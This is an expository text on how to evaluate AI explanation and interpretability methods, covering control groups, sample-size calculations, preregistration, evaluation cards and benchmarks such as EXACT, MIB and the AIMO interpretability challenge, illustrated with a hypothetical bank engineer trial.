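Someone who has the case x and the model's prediction ŷ, knows how they relate to the truth, and can calculate without limit could work out everything the explanation z implies, so seeing z can't improve their best decision. An explanation can help only a user who lacks the time or skill to get the same information from the case itself. Unless the explanation states the answer outright, a user who knows nothing about the subject may not benefit either, because they can't judge whether to believe it.

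The proof assumes a single known model, but an auditor may have to work out which of two models she is dealing with. Two models can give the same answer with different activations, so a tool that reads activations can add information that the conversation does not contain. She could do without the tool only if she had both models' weights and unlimited time to study them, so here too the tool makes up for limited access or time.

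The people in a test therefore need the same limits as the real users. If the bank's engineers normally have an hour, a test that gives them a week may make a useful explanation look useless. A test on students may make an explanation look valuable when experienced engineers would gain nothing from it.

Before recruiting participants, researchers can use the same calculation on existing data to estimate the best possible gain. In the biopsy example, this is the perfect doctor's lead over the doctor who ignores the scans, which is 0.10. If the gain is close to zero, explanations can do little to improve decisions on that task. With the same payoffs and real chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues put the gain at about 0.12. Researchers can then watch people decide without explanations to see how much of the gain they already achieve. In the deception experiment that the paper reanalyses, people's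 unaided decisions achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain.

Comparing the best possible gain with the actual one can also show why a tool helps less than expected. Guo and colleagues had a language model play an auditor judging whether another model learned from toxic comments. The three most important SAE directions contained nearly all the information an ideal auditor could use. Yet showing the simulated auditor five directions raised its accuracy by only 4 points, and showing it one did not help. In such a case, teaching auditors to read the directions may achieve more than building a better SAE.

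### Three comparisons and an invented trial

The test needs a comparison group of engineers who see the model's predictions but get no explanations. Without this group, the team could credit its method with finding faults that engineers would have found anyway, or with help that came from the predictions.

The random control keeps the team from crediting an explanation's content with an effect that any highlighted text might have had. In the deception experiment, one of the three types of explanation that helped people was a heatmap that highlighted ten words at random. It raised accuracy by 7 points (margin of error 3 to 10), while the real heatmap raised it by 10 (7 to 13). Because these ranges overlap, most of the real heatmap's benefit may have come from making people look harder at the text. A researcher who had compared the real heatmap only with no explanation could have attributed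 all 10 points to its content.

Even an explanation whose content helps may not be worth using if something simpler helps as much. The simpler option could be a table of error rates for different groups of applicants for a loan model, or a better prompt for a language model. It could also be telling participants how common each answer is, which Guo and colleagues point out could improve their decisions when they do worse than someone who ignores the cases altogether. The team that developed the explanation method has an incentive to choose a weak alternative, so it should let somebody else choose.

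In a hypothetical trial with all three comparisons, a researcher randomly assigns 400 engineers to four equal groups and gives each engineer an hour to find a fault.

| Group | Found the fault (%) | Lead of the new method (points) | Margin of error for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 | 17 | 3 to 31 |
| Random explanation | 46 | 11 | −3 to 25 |
| Simple table of errors | 55 | 2 | −12 to 16 |
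| New method | 57 | – | – |

The margins come from the standard error of the difference between two groups. For the first row it is

√(0.57 × 0.43/100 + 0.40 × 0.60/100) ≈ 0.07

or 7 points. It is about the same for the other rows, and the margin extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the lead.

The new method clearly beats no help. Its 11-point lead over random explanations could have arisen by chance even if the content of the explanations made no difference. The trial doesn't show that the new method beats the table of errors or that the two are equally good, because the data are compatible with the new method being anywhere from 12 points worse to 16 points better. A team that had compared the new method only with no help could truthfully have reported a 17-point improvement.

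More engineers would narrow the margins. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference d between success rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

people, where 7.85 reflects the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. For the 11-point lead over random explanations, this comes to about 320 per group. For the 2-point lead over the table, it comes to about 9,700.

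The bank may not need to know whether that 2-point lead is real. If finding the fault saves the bank 1,000 euros, a 2-point lead is worth 20 euros per engineer. If the new explanation takes an extra 35 euros' worth of an engineer's time to read, the bank would be better off with the table even if the lead is real. The team should therefore decide before the trial how large a lead would matter and recruit enough people to detect it. Detecting a 10-point lead over the table would take about 370 people per group.

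### Guarding against luck, familiarity and bias

Even a useless method will do well on some outcome if a team measures enough of them. With ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If the team fixes the test's settings in advance, including which outcome counts, it can't present a lucky result as the one it had meant to measure.

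A recent example is *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which examines how researchers score written explanations of neurons. After a pilot with 40 neurons, the researchers wrote down the comparison they would make, the statistical test, and the wording of three possible conclusions. They also promised not to exclude any neurons or change the scoring afterwards, and then extended the work to 400 neurons. For a later experiment, they set the smallest difference that would count and reported "not shown" when the result did not meet their rule. They also list the analyses they had not planned. A plan of this kind doesn't fix a bad metric, though, and a team that already knows which settings make its method look good can write those into the plan.

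Fresh cases also guard against concluding that a method will work on new faults when it only works on the kind its developers practised on. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method for getting language models to explain themselves truthfully. It gained 35 percentage points on questions with a planted hint, a common test in that field, but only 2 points on more general benchmark questions. The engineers' trial would have the same weakness if all 400 engineers looked for the same fault, so it should include many faults of different kinds, most of them new to the developers.

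Familiarity is especially hard to avoid when the explainer is a language model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a test of whether an AI system can reproduce the explanations that human researchers published in six studies of circuits. If the system's underlying model was trained on those studies, it could produce the right explanation from memory without learning anything from the network it is supposed to explain.

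Finally, the test needs to be run by someone who gains nothing from a good result. Methods tend to do better in their own authors' comparisons than in neutral ones, so other users can't assume they will get the same results. But an outsider may use a good method badly. It would be fairer for the developers of each method, including the rivals, to prepare it and write the instructions, and for somebody else to run the trial. Whoever marks the engineers' answers should not know which group they came from.

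### Evaluation cards

Few teams will run such a trial for every new idea, so researchers have proposed several ways to meet some of the requirements at lower cost. The least demanding is paperwork. In May 2026 Gipiškis and Kurasova proposed a card to accompany every paper that introduces a new metric for explanations. Its four parts cover:

1. the metric's name, the property it measures, and whether it involves real users on a real task, people on a simplified task, or no people at all
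2. the models and data for which its results hold, and every assumption behind it
3. the code, the evidence that the metric works, the ways to game it, and the cases where it fails
4. its relationship to other metrics, and its limits

The most unusual field, on gaming, requires the author to describe how a method could get a high score without improving the property that the metric measures. The sample card, which covers the deletion test, mentions pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, so a reader knows to check the altered images before trusting a high score.

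Another field adds a purpose to what would otherwise be a purely technical description. When two metrics disagree, the author must state which one takes priority for the intended use, and why. If a safety auditor needs to know which features the model can't do without, for example, the sample card gives the deletion test priority over its counterpart, which adds pixels to a blank image.

The cards accompany new metrics, so a team that proposes a new method and scores it with an old metric would not have to fill one in. They don't require any particular kind of test or any evidence of benefit to users, and authors can mark a field as not applicable if they give a reason. The inventor of a metric knows its weaknesses best but also has the most reason to play them down, so a rival might write a better entry on how the metric can be gamed. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest that conferences add the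 card to their existing checklists, starting with workshops, and that reviewers check whether authors have filled in the important fields properly.

### Platforms that run other people's methods

A platform can score explanation methods instead of leaving the scoring to their authors. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype from the group that built the benchmark with T and L shapes on noisy backgrounds. A developer downloads the training data, a trained model and a code template, then uploads the finished method. The platform runs it on test images the developer has never seen, compares the explanations with the known answers, and puts the scores on a public leaderboard. Every method explains the same models, and developers can't leave out a metric on which their method scored badly.

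The planned host was Germany's national institute for measurement standards, which is more neutral than a company that sells explanation software. But the people who run the platform also chose its datasets, which come from their own earlier papers and reflect their view that credit to a suppressor variable is an error. A method designed to show what the model uses would lose points for crediting a suppressor that the model does use. Hiding the test images also provides less protection than it seems to, because the recipe for generating the data is public and a developer can practise on any number of similar images.

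EXACT measures whether an explanation is correct by this standard, and Clark and colleagues argue that the field must achieve correctness before other properties become important. The platform involves no users or decisions, so even a perfect score would not show whether the bank's engineers would find more faults with the explanations than without them.

### Shared competitions

Competitions go further by letting rival teams prepare their own entries. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests tools that look inside language models. It has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the digit it carries in an addition. Two of the main tasks have long been popular in the field, and the designers chose the other two because hardly anyone had studied them this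 way. Final scores come from private test sets.

In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The benchmark keeps the circuit as it is and replaces the activity of everything outside it with activity from an altered sentence. The circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is how far the model's score for "Mary" exceeds its score for the answer to the altered sentence. N is the whole network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is an empty circuit. If m is 4 for the whole network, 3 for the circuit and 0 for the empty circuit, f is 0.75. A circuit that leaves out the parts that normally count against "Mary" might reach 5, which gives an f of 1.25.

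Whether 1.25 is better than 0.75 depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what makes the model good at the task may prefer the larger number, but someone who wants to explain everything the model does, including its errors, should consider the two circuits equally good, since both are 0.25 away from 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore calculate two scores over circuits of many sizes, one that rewards a high f and one that measures the distance from 1. They also score random circuits as a control. On the language models, random circuits had distance scores between 0.68 and 0.75, where 0 is best, while the best method on each task scored between 0 and 0.18. In the other track, SAE directions were no better than the model's ordinary neurons.

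Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used the benchmark. Four teams entered ten methods. In the circuit track, one team's entry did especially well on distance from 1 and another's had the best results on the score that rewards a high f, so there was no clear winner. Arad and Belinkov had co-written the first of these entries. The organisers of a shared competition may therefore still have a stake in the results, although private test data make it harder for them to favour their own work by accident.

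A very flexible method was among the best in the track for variables. Arad and colleagues warn that such a method may be able to find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have. Its high score would then reflect what the method learned rather than what the model does. Entrants could check this by running the same method on a network with random weights.

The benchmark is meant to show which methods are best "in general, regardless of downstream application", so it isn't tied to a particular user or decision. A newer proposal, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), is built around a hypothetical laboratory or school choosing among models that are equally good at mathematics. Some of these models may solve a problem only in its familiar form. Each entry receives a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change, such as different numbers,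 and predicts whether the model will usually still answer correctly after the change. The organisers check the predictions by running the model on the changed problems. The test uses 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, which makes about 240 cases.

The rules allow entries to use the model's weights, its activations or simple statistics about its answers, so methods that examine the model's internals have to compete with simpler ones. Guessing would be right half the time. In early trials on one model, a classifier that read activations was right 58 percent of the time, and one based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69 percent of the time, though the margins of error overlap. Because an entry only has to output yes or no, a win would show that the model contains useful information about its own reliability, but not that anyone has an explanation a person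 could use.

### Cost, and when a cheaper score will do

At 80 euros an hour, the engineers' time would cost 32,000 euros for the invented trial and about 1.6 million euros to settle the 2-point difference. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes human evaluation as impractical for automated research, where software may produce explanations faster than people can judge them.

Cheaper tests can still measure a real outcome. The investigations by Karvonen and colleagues, which measured the effects of editing a prompt, cost a dollar or two each. With a less expensive investigator model, successful investigations cost under a tenth of that, and the answer key was no less accurate. A bank could run a similar test by having software repair whichever column an explanation ranked highest. The formal score would be the share of correct repairs, which is the outcome the bank cares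 about, so nobody would have to show that the score predicts anything else.

In other cases, a formal score can replace a trial with people once someone has shown that it predicts the outcome for them. Doctors use blood pressure this way because trials have shown that drugs that lower it also prevent strokes. Suppose similar trials with the bank's engineers found that each improvement of 0.1 in a faithfulness score, between 0.5 and 0.8, helped 5 percent more of them find the fault. The team could then compare new versions of its method by score alone, as long as the scores stayed in that range and the users and faults remained similar. A score of 0.95 or a version for loan officers would need a new trial.

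Such a link can also break when developers start to aim for the score, because writing better explanations may no longer be the easiest way to raise it. An occasional trial with engineers would reveal this. The team might score 20 versions, then give engineers only the highest-scoring one, a random control and the simple table. It would choose versions mainly by score but base its claims on the engineers' results.

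A team that can't do even this can make a smaller claim. If it compared its method only with giving engineers no help, it can report that they found more faults with the method than without it. It needs the random control to claim that the content of the explanations made the difference, and the table of errors to recommend the method to the bank.
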